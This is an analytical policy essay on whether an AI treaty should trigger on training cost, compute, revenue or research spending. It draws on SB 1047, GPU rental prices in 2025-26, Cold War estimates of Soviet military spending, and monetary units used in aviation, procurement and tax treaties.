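SB 1047 required a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so coverage depends on whichever threshold takes more compute to reach. For about the first year, that is the compute threshold. After that it is the cost threshold, and some runs that were originally covered no longer are. By the fifth year, a developer could carry out a training run three and a half times the size of the example run without being covered.

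If meeting either test is enough, a training run is covered once it reaches the lower threshold. The dollar threshold then matters mainly in the first year, when it covers some runs below 10^26 FLOP. Later, almost any run that costs $100 million has already passed the compute threshold, so the dollar threshold adds only wasteful or unusually expensive runs. Falling chip prices don't loosen this kind of rule, but rising prices tighten it because runs reach $100 million with less compute.

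If the aim is to keep the trigger at a fixed amount of computing, indexing the sum to consumer prices moves it further from that amount, because the sum rises while computing gets cheaper. To keep covering runs of 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the sum would have to fall to about $20 million after five years. Legislators could tie it to an index of computing prices instead, but if it followed those prices exactly, it would be a compute trigger expressed in dollars.

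The upward drift suits anyone who mainly wants to spare small companies. Indexing the $100 million to inflation keeps it equally far beyond a start-up's budget, however much compute it buys. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for a compute threshold that rises slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply, and a fixed sum achieves this without further votes. Legislators who set a fixed sum in effect choose a threshold that keeps rising in the long run to follow the frontier, but Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should do that or fall, because better algorithms will give smaller models dangerous capabilities.

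Even so, the compute that a fixed sum buys grows much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The former rises by 0.14 orders of magnitude (38 percent) a year, while the latter grows about fourfold, on the figure Heim and Koessler cite. A $100 million trigger could therefore cover more developers every year while no longer covering runs of 10^26 FLOP, so some critics could be right that it is too strict and others that it is too lax.

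### What happened to rents

H100 rents rose from late 2025, although most people in the market had until then expected them to fall considerably as Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, became available. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract reached a low of $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025, passed $2 in late January and stood at $2.35 by March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

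Rising memory prices were part of the reason. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left fewer chips to rent. Demand was also rising, especially from image generation and from AI agents that work on long tasks. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells research on this market, so I would discount its enthusiasm a little, but later figures from other sources are even higher.

 

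| Date | What the price measures | H100 price per hour | Cost of the example run | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | $119 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | $165 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed transactions | $2.74 | $192 million | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median of advertised rates | $3.53 | $248 million | 4.0 × 10^25 |
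| 28 November 2026 | "Implied" price, index unnamed | $2.95 | $207 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |

The October 2026 prices come from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and the November price from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), both market notes from EconoTimes, a minor outlet. If rents had followed the 0.14 trend from $1.70, they would have been about $1.23 in October 2026, less than half the transaction price of $2.74. The two indices cover different contracts, so the exact ratio means little, but the shortage clearly reversed the fall for a year.

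Reports of a glut followed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of that report, says that multi-year rents for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* traces the figure to one unnamed executive. The head of Featherless AI, speaking on the record, reported signing three- to five-year leases on Blackwell chips at up to 20 percent below October's average. The smallest and best-documented fall was in the on-demand rate for the B200, a Blackwell chip, which dropped by 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November on an index from Ornn, a price-tracking company.

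One cause was American export policy. In November the US government announced that shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries would need its permission, and that it would restrict data centres abroad from renting such chips to Chinese firms. Data centres across Asia that had counted on Chinese customers tried to sell that capacity to American customers instead, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rent for a B300, the B200's successor, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, still above the $4.55 it had been a year earlier.

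Using market prices in a treaty is awkward because one signatory's trade policy can move the threshold for all of them. If H100 rents fell by 35 percent from $2 an hour, the example run would cost $91 million instead of $140 million. Under a rule like SB 1047's, which fixes the price when training starts, a developer might be able to avoid the threshold by waiting a few weeks. Prices inside China rose instead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 rack selling for about $600,000 internationally fetched $2.8 million there. If each state used its own market's prices, the amount of computing that the same fixed sum buys could rise in one state and fall in another.

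### Older and newer chips

The 0.14 trend depends on developers moving to newer chips that perform more operations per dollar. In late November 2026, however, newer chips cost more per operation to rent. The table uses EconoTimes' prices for 28 November and keeps utilisation at 40 percent.

| Chip | Price per hour | Chip-hours for the example run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 70 million | $207 million |
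| H200 | $6.88 | 70 million | $483 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | 31 million | $294 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | 31 million | $335 million |

The H200 is no faster than the H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic in the example run, yet it rented for more than twice as much. Much of what customers pay for in newer hardware has little to do with that arithmetic. SemiAnalysis notes that the newest systems are best at serving large models to users, while training can still be cheapest per unit of work on H100s.

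The run could cost less on B200s than on H100s if the developer can use less precise numbers. Blackwell chips have a 4-bit mode about four times as fast as their 16-bit mode, and the H100 has no equivalent. If the whole run could use it at the same utilisation, the B200 bill would drop from $294 million to about $73 million. Developers keep at least part of their training in more precise formats, so the real saving would be smaller, but the same number of operations could still cost either more or less than the trigger amount, depending on how much of the run used the 4-bit mode.

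A regulator who averaged prices across chip types would create another kind of drift. The simple average of the four prices above is $7.55. At that price the example run costs $530 million on H100s and $233 million on B200s, so a developer could cut its reported cost by more than half by choosing faster chips. The average would also rise whenever an expensive new chip joined the list, even if no existing price had changed.

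### Rental indices and futures

SB 1047 asked for an average market price without saying where to find one. Several companies now publish figures that could serve:

- SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month for its index of one-year H100 contracts, and checks the answers against actual transactions.
- The same firm also has hourly indices for the A100, H100 and B200. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean of prices from large clouds, smaller ones and rental marketplaces, combined with contract surveys.
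- Silicon Data publishes daily benchmarks of on-demand rents.
- Liquid Compute, the source of The Business Times' B300 prices, tracks more than 200 data-centre companies.

Sources for chip rental prices don't agree very well. In mid-October, the advertised H100 rate was 29 percent above the transaction price. In late November, B300s cost $7.19 an hour on Liquid Compute's index and $10.85 in EconoTimes' report four days later. That difference alone raises the cost of the example run from $222 million to $335 million.

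Exchanges plan to offer futures on these indices. A future fixes a price today for a later date, so a developer could use one to protect itself against rising rents. CME Group (2026), which runs the Chicago exchanges, announced its plan in May, when its partner Silicon Data said that prices can vary dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. In August CME Group (2026) set a launch date of 5 October for two contracts, each worth a month's rent of an H100 or B200. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has a rival plan and has signed a deal with Ornn.

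The October launch needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would not come in time. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered something similar. By late October the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a request for comments and the exchanges were still preparing, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. As of early December 2026, neither exchange was known to have started trading.

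Futures would give a treaty a public price that many traders watch, but they would complicate any rule based on actual spending. A developer could lock in the rent for the example run with about 96,000 one-month H100 contracts. If rents then doubled, its profit on the futures would offset the higher bill, and the rule's drafters would have to decide whether to subtract that profit from its spending. A rule based on a notional price would avoid this problem.

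The bigger weakness is that the public indices mostly cover customers other than frontier developers. SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories dominate contracts of four to five years, for clusters that can hold tens of thousands of chips. Its free index covers one-year deals, and Silicon Data's benchmarks cover rentals with no commitment, where providers often leave the price unchanged for long periods. Prices for short rentals and long contracts can move in opposite directions. According to 财联社, SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters in November from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive. If he was right, an on-demand index would have fallen while frontier training became more expensive.

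### The falling cost of a given capability

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, because they find better designs, data and training methods. The cost of matching an existing model falls with both the compute required and the price per FLOP.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require regulatory approval for frontier models, put algorithmic progress at about the same pace as growth in training compute, which was over fourfold a year. Epoch AI's estimate from the same year is slower, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months (range roughly 5 to 14 months).

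DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on this rate. Released 21 months after GPT-4, it did at least as well on most standard tests and used about a sixth of the compute, which also implies that the compute needed halved every eight months. One pair of models is weak evidence, particularly as V3 also learned from other models.

The next table takes a model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 and estimates the cost of matching it in 2028.

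| Pace of algorithmic progress | Price per FLOP falls by 28% a year | Price per FLOP stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | $160,000 | $590,000 |
| Halving every 8 months | $650,000 | $2.3 million |
| Halving every 14 months | $3.8 million | $14 million |

Even in the slowest case, with no fall in chip prices, the cost drops by more than 90 percent. The 2026 shortage had a small effect by comparison. H100 contract prices rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months, which offset less than four months of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's central rate.

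*Certified Safe* expects a regulator to oversee few models, because reaching dangerous capabilities takes large investments. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability probably does need a large investment. But if the example run produced one at a cost of $140 million, a later developer could reproduce it for under $100 million after about four months, with chip rents unchanged and algorithms improving at the central rate. A fixed compute threshold would miss the cheaper copy too, since better algorithms reduce the number of operations as well as the cost, but a fall in chip prices would not affect whether a run crosses that threshold.

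## Earlier attempts to compare spending and fix sums of money between states

During the Cold War, American analysts tried to estimate Soviet military spending, and the United Nations tried to get governments to report their military budgets in a comparable form. Fixing sums of money in treaties on air travel, public procurement and tax has been easier. Drafters needed amounts that would have the same value in every member state for years, and they mostly succeeded in finding them.

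### Pricing Soviet forces in dollars

The Soviet government published a single figure for defence each year. Becker (1980), in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, told a congressional subcommittee that almost nobody in the West accepted it. The CIA set the figure aside and counted Soviet troops, weapons, bases and operations, then multiplied the quantity of each by what it would cost in the United States. It valued a Soviet sergeant at the cost of an American sergeant with similar duties, and a Soviet tank at what an American factory would charge to build it.

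The CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980) values Soviet soldiers and missiles at American prices, which are notional prices in the sense used for SB 1047. It puts the Soviet total for 1979 at about $165 billion, some 50 percent above the American total of $108 billion. Pay for uniformed personnel made up about 35 percent of the Soviet figure over the decade, so a real pay rise of 10 percent for American troops would have added nearly $6 billion to estimated Soviet costs with no change in Soviet forces. Similarly, a rise in American cloud prices would raise the reported cost of a Chinese training run under any treaty that used those prices.

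The CIA thought its total for the late 1970s was unlikely to be wrong by more than 10 percent, though it admitted that this judgement was largely subjective. That margin is good for an estimate made without the other side's help, but it would leave inspectors unable to settle a case between $90 million and $110 million. The CIA was most confident about pay, followed by weapons and construction, and least confident about research and development, which it could estimate only in aggregate. AI training falls mostly under this last category. Satellites can photograph a data centre much as they photographed missile sites, but they can't distinguish a final training run from a month of experiments. Becker similarly pointed out that satellites couldn't show the insides of Soviet factories or their prices.

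The CIA also warned that its dollar figures did not measure what the Soviet Union actually spent or how heavily defence weighed on its economy. Analysts needed ruble figures for both. Regulators face the same choice when they design a cost trigger. A common price list is enough to identify large training runs, but to identify developers that can afford to comply, regulators need to know what those developers actually paid.

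### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA announced that its ruble estimates had been far too low. Noren's paper *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* gives the old and new figures in constant 1970 prices.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet defence spending, 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion rubles |
| Soviet defence spending, 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion rubles |
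| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national output | Under 8% | 11–13% |

About 90 percent of the increase came from a new understanding of ruble prices and costs. The CIA had found few additional forces, and its dollar estimates barely changed. It had priced many weapons in dollars and converted those prices to rubles at ratios that made Soviet weapons look much cheaper to produce than they were. An inspector could make the same mistake with the example run by counting all 70 million chip-hours correctly but pricing them at $1 each when the developer had paid $2.

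Few people in Washington believed that prices could account for so large a change, and Becker describes their reaction as "frank disbelief." Critics who had called the old figures too low felt vindicated, while Representative Les Aspin took the new ones as evidence that the Soviet Union could hardly expand its forces much further. Noren notes that confidence in the spending estimates fell just as better intelligence improved the counts of Soviet forces. This is a discouraging precedent for a cost trigger, because a state that revised its estimate of a rival's training run from $70 million to $140 million would have trouble persuading anyone that it had only corrected a price.

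The CIA then erred in the other direction. Through the late 1970s it reported that Soviet defence spending was still growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, but in 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. According to Noren, senior CIA officials and the Department of Defense strongly resisted the new estimate, which came while President Reagan was expanding the American military.

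### Holzman's criticism and the CIA's defence

Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, argued for years that the CIA overstated Soviet spending. One of his main objections was that the CIA's dollar comparison priced Soviet conscripts at the wages of American volunteers, even though the Soviet Union used so many conscripts because they were cheap. This is the index-number problem from the discussion of exchange rates, in which each country's spending looks larger at the other's prices.

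The CIA did not deny the bias, but when it priced both countries' forces in rubles instead of dollars, the Soviet total was still about 30 percent higher. A CIA paper defending the estimates concludes that the Soviet commitment was greater "whichever currency is used". The geometric mean of the dollar ratio, 1.5, and the ruble ratio, 1.3, puts Soviet spending about 40 percent above American spending.

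Critics replied that the ruble calculation was too crude to settle anything. Becker, a RAND Corporation researcher who broadly defended the CIA's work, thought a more detailed version would probably shrink the Soviet lead further, though nobody could say by how much. Ruble prices were hard to set for American equipment that Soviet industry could not make. They would be enormous or even infinite, and a few such items could dominate the total. Analysts could use the price of a close substitute or leave those items out, but either choice would affect the result. There was also little demand for ruble figures. Becker quotes an American general who called them "rather meaningless to us, since we don't spend rubles".

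The same difficulty would arise in pricing an American training run in yuan, because China can't make the newest NVIDIA chips and its developers can't freely buy them. A Chinese official could use the chips' grey-market price or the price of enough Huawei chips to do the same work. In late 2026, a rack of B300s on the grey market cost more than four times the international price, so using grey-market prices would make American runs look extremely expensive.

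The CIA's reply to Holzman seems reasonable on the question of which country devoted more resources to defence, provided its ruble estimate was roughly right. But it would be a poor argument for a dollar threshold, because the two ratios differ by about 15 percent, enough to value the same training run at $93 million by one method and $107 million by the other.

A review committee appointed by the House intelligence committee later expressed serious reservations about the CIA's methods and reporting, which it thought had made the estimates too high. Holzman (1994), in *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, considered even that verdict too lenient. In another document, the CIA described the comparison as one of its most requested products and conceded that it "may inspire as much public confusion as insight".

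### The 10 percent cut at the United Nations

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent and give part of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in a resolution, as the United Nations' *Reduction of military budgets* (1988) records. None of the other four permanent members supported it.

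The UN General Assembly passed a companion resolution, *Reduction of the military budgets of the States permanent members* (1973), by 93 votes to 2, with 26 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General for an expert study that would also cover other states with major economic and military potential. That study led to more than a decade of technical work.

The experts' task was easier in one respect than comparing training runs, because a cut of 10 percent needs no exchange rate. Each state measures its own budget in its own currency. The states still need a common definition of military spending and a price index. If prices rise by 8 percent in a year, a state that spends 10 percent less money cuts its real budget by almost 17 percent, and a state that spends the same amount of money cuts it by about 7 percent. States need PPPs to compare the size of their budgets or to agree on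 a ceiling in money. A cost trigger is also a threshold set in money, so it needs a definition of cost, a price basis and a conversion rate.

The experts took up these problems in stages:

- **Reporting (1980).** A panel tested a standard form on volunteer states with different budget systems. The form divided spending by type, such as pay, procurement and research, and by branch of the armed forces. The test went well enough for the General Assembly to invite all members to use the form every year.
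- **Refinement (1982).** A second report dealt with problems in the form and in comparing the results between countries and over time.
- **Prices (1985).** A third group built trial price indexes and PPPs for military spending. Eight Western and neutral states took part, among them the United States, Britain and Sweden, and the group concluded that such measures were feasible.

These exercises, in which the Soviet Union did not take part, showed that governments willing to share their figures could make them reasonably comparable. But the volunteers were mostly allies or neutrals with no reason to hide spending from one another, so the tests showed little about how the method would work between rivals.

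No agreed cut followed. Western governments first wanted figures that could be compared and checked. The Soviet Union saw this demand as a way to postpone the cut, and offered its published budget as the starting point. That budget was about 17 billion rubles in 1975, while the CIA's estimate was 55 to 60 billion. A ten percent cut would have been about 1.7 billion rubles by the published figure and at least 5.5 billion by the CIA's. The Soviet government could also have cut the published budget and moved the same spending to another ministry, and no foreign inspector could have noticed.

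Arms-control negotiators made more progress with objects they could count than with spending. Becker points out that the Soviet side supplied data on the number of weapons systems covered during talks on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could check such numbers by satellite. This suggests that rival states might share chip counts some years before invoices.

### Military purchasing-power parities since the Cold War

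Since the Cold War, mostly individual scholars have compared real defence spending across countries. *The Military Rise of China* (Robertson, 2023) states that no statistical agency or defence department has published such comparisons in that time. Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, calculates military-specific exchange rates from the relative costs of personnel, operations and equipment. *The Real Military Balance* (Robertson, 2022) covers 59 countries.

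Neither market exchange rates nor economy-wide purchasing power parities (PPPs) convert military budgets well. VoxEU's *Why military purchasing power parity matters* explains that market rates understate spending on forces with low-paid soldiers, while economy-wide PPPs may overstate spending on weapons, whose prices need not follow local wages. The choice of conversion has a large effect on how China's military spending compares with that of the United States.

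| Source | Conversion | China's military budget as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson and Sin (2015) | Market rate | 18% |
| Robertson and Sin (2015) | PPP | 33% |
| Robertson (2023) | Market rate, implied by the next row | About 37% |
| Robertson (2023) | PPP | 59% |
| Robertson, in an article for general readers | Costs of defence services | About 75% |

The first two figures come from the World Economic Forum's *How much does China spend on its military?* (2015) and the last from Onlinekhabar's *China's military might is much closer to the US*. The estimates describe different years, so some of the rise reflects real growth in Chinese spending. But a range this wide from one scholar and his co-author suggests that a treaty body could not just look up the right rate. Other published estimates put Chinese spending anywhere from a quarter of the American budget to nearly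 equal to it, a range that Robertson calls implausible.

Robertson's 2023 figure for China's military spending is 60 percent higher than the figure at market exchange rates. Applied to the 500 million yuan version of the example run, the same correction would raise its cost from $75 million to $119 million. That would overstate the run's cost, because most of the spending on a training run goes to hardware, whereas Robertson finds that China's military is much more labour-intensive than America's. The method is more useful for AI than the numbers are, but to apply it statisticians would need budget data that developers don't publish.

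*Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, observes that lawmakers still cite these comparisons in support of both higher and lower defence budgets.

### The gold franc

The Warsaw Convention of 1929, a treaty on international air transport, limited what an airline owed for lost cargo to 250 francs per kilogram. The drafters defined each franc as 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure, rather than as an ordinary French franc, so that the limit would keep its value even if France or any other government devalued its currency.

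This worked while governments fixed an official price for gold. The last American price was $42.22 an ounce, which gives:

- 250 × 65.5 milligrams × 0.9 ≈ 14.74 grams of pure gold per kilogram of cargo
- 14.74 ÷ 31.10 grams per ounce × $42.22 ≈ $20 per kilogram, or $9.07 per pound

Congress abolished the official price in 1978. In March 1979 Franklin Mint, a company that made collectors' coins, gave Trans World Airlines (TWA) four packages weighing 714 pounds to fly to London, and the airline lost them. Franklin Mint said they were worth $250,000 but had not declared a special value, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in its brief. Everyone accepted that the Convention applied and that TWA was liable. The dispute was over how to convert francs into dollars, and the courts had four possible methods. The table applies each method to the shipment, using approximate rates for March 1979.

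| What a gold franc converts to | Limit for 714 pounds |
|---|---|
| Gold at the last official price | $6,500 |
| Special drawing rights, at the 17 per kilogram set in a 1975 protocol | $7,100 |
| Ordinary French francs | $19,000 |
| Gold at the market price of about $240 an ounce | $37,000 |

The appeals court applied the old official gold price to this shipment, but it ruled, as McGilchrist describes in *Franklin Mint Corpn. v. Trans World Airlines Inc*, that the limits would be unenforceable in future cases. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Franklin Mint Corp* (1984) rejected the second ruling, holding that the treaty limit had survived the end of the official gold price and that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, could continue to use $9.07 a pound. A law-journal note, *Franklin Mint Corporation v. Trans World Airlines, Inc*, calls this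 the lowest amount feasible under the Convention. The board had set that figure in 1974, and American consumer prices roughly doubled over the next ten years, so the protection that the drafters had tried to preserve with gold lost about half its value.

A treaty with a trigger in dollars would not have this problem, because the meaning of a dollar is not in dispute, but one that tied its price list to "the average H100 rental rate" easily could. Cloud companies will eventually stop renting H100s, and the publisher of the index may discontinue it sooner. Inspectors would then have to choose between the last published rate, a newer chip's rate and some adjustment for speed, and their governments would know in advance which choice favoured their own laboratories. The treaty should name the successor to its index, or the body that will choose one.

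### Special drawing rights

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has replaced the Warsaw Convention between most countries, states its limits in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The SDR's value comes from a basket of five currencies: the dollar, the euro, the Chinese renminbi, the yen and the pound (PortCalls, *Global air liability limits to increase by yearend*, 2024). The IMF publishes the rate, so a court only has to look it up. On 18 October 2024 one SDR was worth $1.33, according to *International air travel liability limits set to increase* (2024) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for air transport.

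For an AI treaty, the SDR basket's main attraction is political, since no government's currency becomes the standard. The practical gain is small because the yuan makes up only about 12 percent of the basket. If the yuan rose by 4.7 percent against the other four currencies, it would still rise by about 4.1 percent against the SDR.

The procedure for keeping the sum up to date is more useful. ICAO reviews the limits every five years and revises them if inflation in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR has passed 10 percent. The 2024 review used a factor of 17.9 percent, according to Augusta Abogados' *Revision of the limits of liability under the Montreal Convention 1999*. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) shows the result for passenger deaths and injuries:

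**128,821 SDRs × 1.179 ≈ 151,880 SDRs**

The original Montreal Convention set the figure at 100,000. No parliament has to ratify the change. According to the airline association IATA (2024), the new limits take effect for every member unless a majority of them register disapproval, which they had about three months to do in 2024. ICAO's *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024) then asked governments to adjust their own laws to match.

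A cost trigger could use almost the same procedure, including the rule that states consent unless they object, but the review would have to be annual and track chip prices instead of inflation. Governments might be slower to accept it, because a lower trigger could bring a state's leading laboratory under inspection, while a higher limit for lost luggage has little effect on a state.

Both aviation treaties base the cargo limit on weight, so nobody has to establish what the lost goods cost to produce, though the claimant still has to prove damage. The shipping documents recorded the weight of Franklin Mint's coins, and the coins' disputed value of $250,000 did not affect the limit. The closest equivalent in AI is a notional price multiplied by chip-hours.

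### Procurement thresholds

The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement opens large public contracts in member states to foreign bidders. Its thresholds are in SDRs, and each member converts them into its own currency for a fixed period. The EU's rules, in *Scope, Definitions and General Principles*, use the euro's average daily value over the 24 months to the end of August, and the result applies from the following January. The European Commission rounds down to the nearest thousand euros so that rounding never exempts a contract the agreement covers. Regulators could round a cost trigger down for the same reason.

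Other trade agreements convert and adjust their thresholds differently. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Thresholds*, from a treaty with New Zealand, sets thresholds of 130,000 SDRs for goods and 5 million for construction, converted at a two-year average of IMF rates. The UK government's *UK-New Zealand Free Trade Agreement, Chapter 19, Annex 19A* uses a three-year average and also raises the sum with inflation in the SDR's currencies, weighted by each currency's share. The United States recalculates its dollar thresholds every two years, except for some that it never adjusts, according to Djaghe's *U.S. Procurement Thresholds for 2018-19*.

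The measured amount is the value of a contract, which the purchasing authority estimates before it invites bids. Like SB 1047's requirement to estimate costs at the start of training, this creates a temptation to keep the estimate below the threshold. The procurement agreement therefore forbids authorities to split a contract or choose a valuation method for that purpose. Companies that lose business can challenge a breach before a domestic review body, and they usually have a fair idea of what the work should cost. There is no obvious equivalent to these companies when a developer under-reports the cost of a training run. A rival laboratory might suspect the figure, but it would not have seen the developer's supply contracts.

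### The €750 million revenue line

The global minimum tax is the closest precedent in scale. Agence Europe's *OECD converts international agreement on global minimum tax into national rules* reported in December 2021 that 137 countries had agreed to it. The tax sets a minimum rate of 15 percent, and the OECD's model rules apply it to multinational groups that reported revenue of at least €750 million in two of the four preceding years.

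A revenue threshold has three advantages that a cost trigger lacks. Revenue comes from the parent company's consolidated accounts, which auditors usually check before any tax office sees them. Transfer prices don't affect the total. Tax authorities also have an incentive to check it, because under the agreement's original design other countries could collect tax that the parent's country had not.

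Testing over several years prevents one unusual year or exchange-rate swing from bringing a group under the tax. This would be a mistake for AI, because a developer could train one $300 million model, spend little for the next three years and never meet the test, even though the later drop in spending would not make the model less capable.

The rules for the global minimum tax (Pillar Two) specify which exchange rates to use. According to OECD Pillars' *Belgium issues a circular on Pillar Two currency conversion*, the OECD's 2025 commentary requires the average rate for the December before the tax year begins. KPMG's *Belgian currency conversion rules for global minimum tax* (2026) adds that groups must use the European Central Bank's rates where the national threshold is in euros. If the European Central Bank publishes no rate for a currency, groups use the rate from the central bank of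 the country applying the tax.

An older OECD standard uses the same €750 million threshold to decide which corporate groups must report their profits country by country. It let governments set an equivalent in their own currency at January 2015 exchange rates and keep it without updating it. The American threshold is still $850 million. A fixed amount is convenient for companies, but its value drifts away from €750 million as exchange rates move.

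For a training run that costs 685 million yuan in 2026, each of these rules would convert a $100 million trigger into yuan differently. The table approximates the December average with the midpoint rate for early January 2026.

| Conversion rule | Yuan per dollar | $100 million in yuan | Is the run covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on the day, 3 December 2026 | 6.71 | 671 million | Yes |
| Average for the December before the year starts (minimum tax) | About 7.02 | 702 million | No |
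| Average over the 24 months to August 2025 (procurement) | About 7.2 | 720 million | No |
| Frozen at January 2015 (country-by-country reports) | About 6.2 | 620 million | Yes |

The parties only have to choose one of these answers and keep to it, since none is more correct than the others. The minimum tax rule looks best for AI, because a developer would know the trigger in its own currency before the year began and the figure would never be much more than a year out of date.

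### A unit of account and a cost

All these solutions fix a unit of account, the measure in which a treaty states a sum, but they don't determine what a thing cost. In the Franklin Mint case, both sides agreed on the weight of 714 pounds and disagreed about the value of the franc. Soviet military spending presented the opposite problem, since the amount was unclear even though the currency was not in question. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the defence budget for that year was 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the 20.2 billion that his government had published. The lower figure had left out most spending on weapons and research.

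Using a basket of currencies or a December average could not have reconciled those figures, and it would not settle most disagreements over the example run. Even if two states adopted the minimum tax's conversion rules in full, one could report the run at $64 million by counting the amortised cost of the developer's own chips plus electricity, while the other could report it at $140 million by counting rent.

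The CIA's dollar method comes closer to a solution because it valued both sides' forces at one set of prices and ignored what the Soviet government claimed to have paid. Its great weakness was that the United States chose the prices while the Soviet Union disclosed almost nothing. Under a treaty, the parties could negotiate the price list beforehand, possibly in SDRs, and update it by ICAO's procedure, but they would still have to count one another's chip-hours.

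## Cost compared with compute, revenue and research spending as a treaty trigger

If states have to count one another's chip-hours anyway, they may not need a cost trigger. They could instead base the trigger on the number of operations used to train a model, or on the developer's revenue or research budget. These alternatives were mostly proposed for use within one country, and a treaty has somewhat different requirements.

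### What a good trigger has to do

Heim and Koessler want a measure that tracks risk, resists circumvention, is available before training and can be checked by outsiders. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) ask for much the same in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, and add clarity and flexibility. California has put some of these criteria into law. By January 2027 and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

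A treaty trigger has to meet five tests. It must be known before training, give the same result in every country, be hard to evade, be checkable by another state, and be related to risk.

### Compute

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on scaling laws, the observed tendency of a model's prediction errors to shrink as training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. These relationships are all imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. However, they rate it as hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Capability tests are much easier to evade, because a developer can make the model underperform.

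Heim and Koessler rank eleven possible measures, and neither cost nor revenue is among them. They mention cost only as something that compute tracks. They estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. That sum buys 39 million chip-hours, which is enough only if the chips run at 72 percent of their peak speed, far above the rates that developers have reported for large runs. At 40 percent, the same number of operations costs $126 million. A $100 million trigger would therefore cover the run under the second estimate but not the first, although the amount of compute and the hourly rent are the same.

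Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming less closely tied to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's thresholds. The extra computing happens when someone uses the model, so a count of training operations leaves it out. This is a serious objection to a compute trigger, but it doesn't support a cost trigger, which leaves out the same computing unless it also counts the expense of running the model.

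States would also have to agree on which operations count. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, while the introductory text of the European Union's AI Act suggests adding fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. The choice mattered little when post-training took about 1 percent of the total, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates of 10 to 20 percent for newer models. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and post-training makes up 15 percent of the total, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, so the model crosses a 10^26 threshold only under the European approach. With a cost trigger, states would have to agree both on which operations count and on how to price them.

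### The California report on cost

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), divides thresholds into four kinds, according to whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model's behaviour or its impact on society. The cost category includes compute as well as money. They advise against using any threshold in this category alone, but think compute may be the most attractive of them because monetary cost is hard to calibrate across developers. They don't elaborate, but the example run illustrates the difficulty, since it costs $64 million on self-owned chips and $140 million on rented ones.

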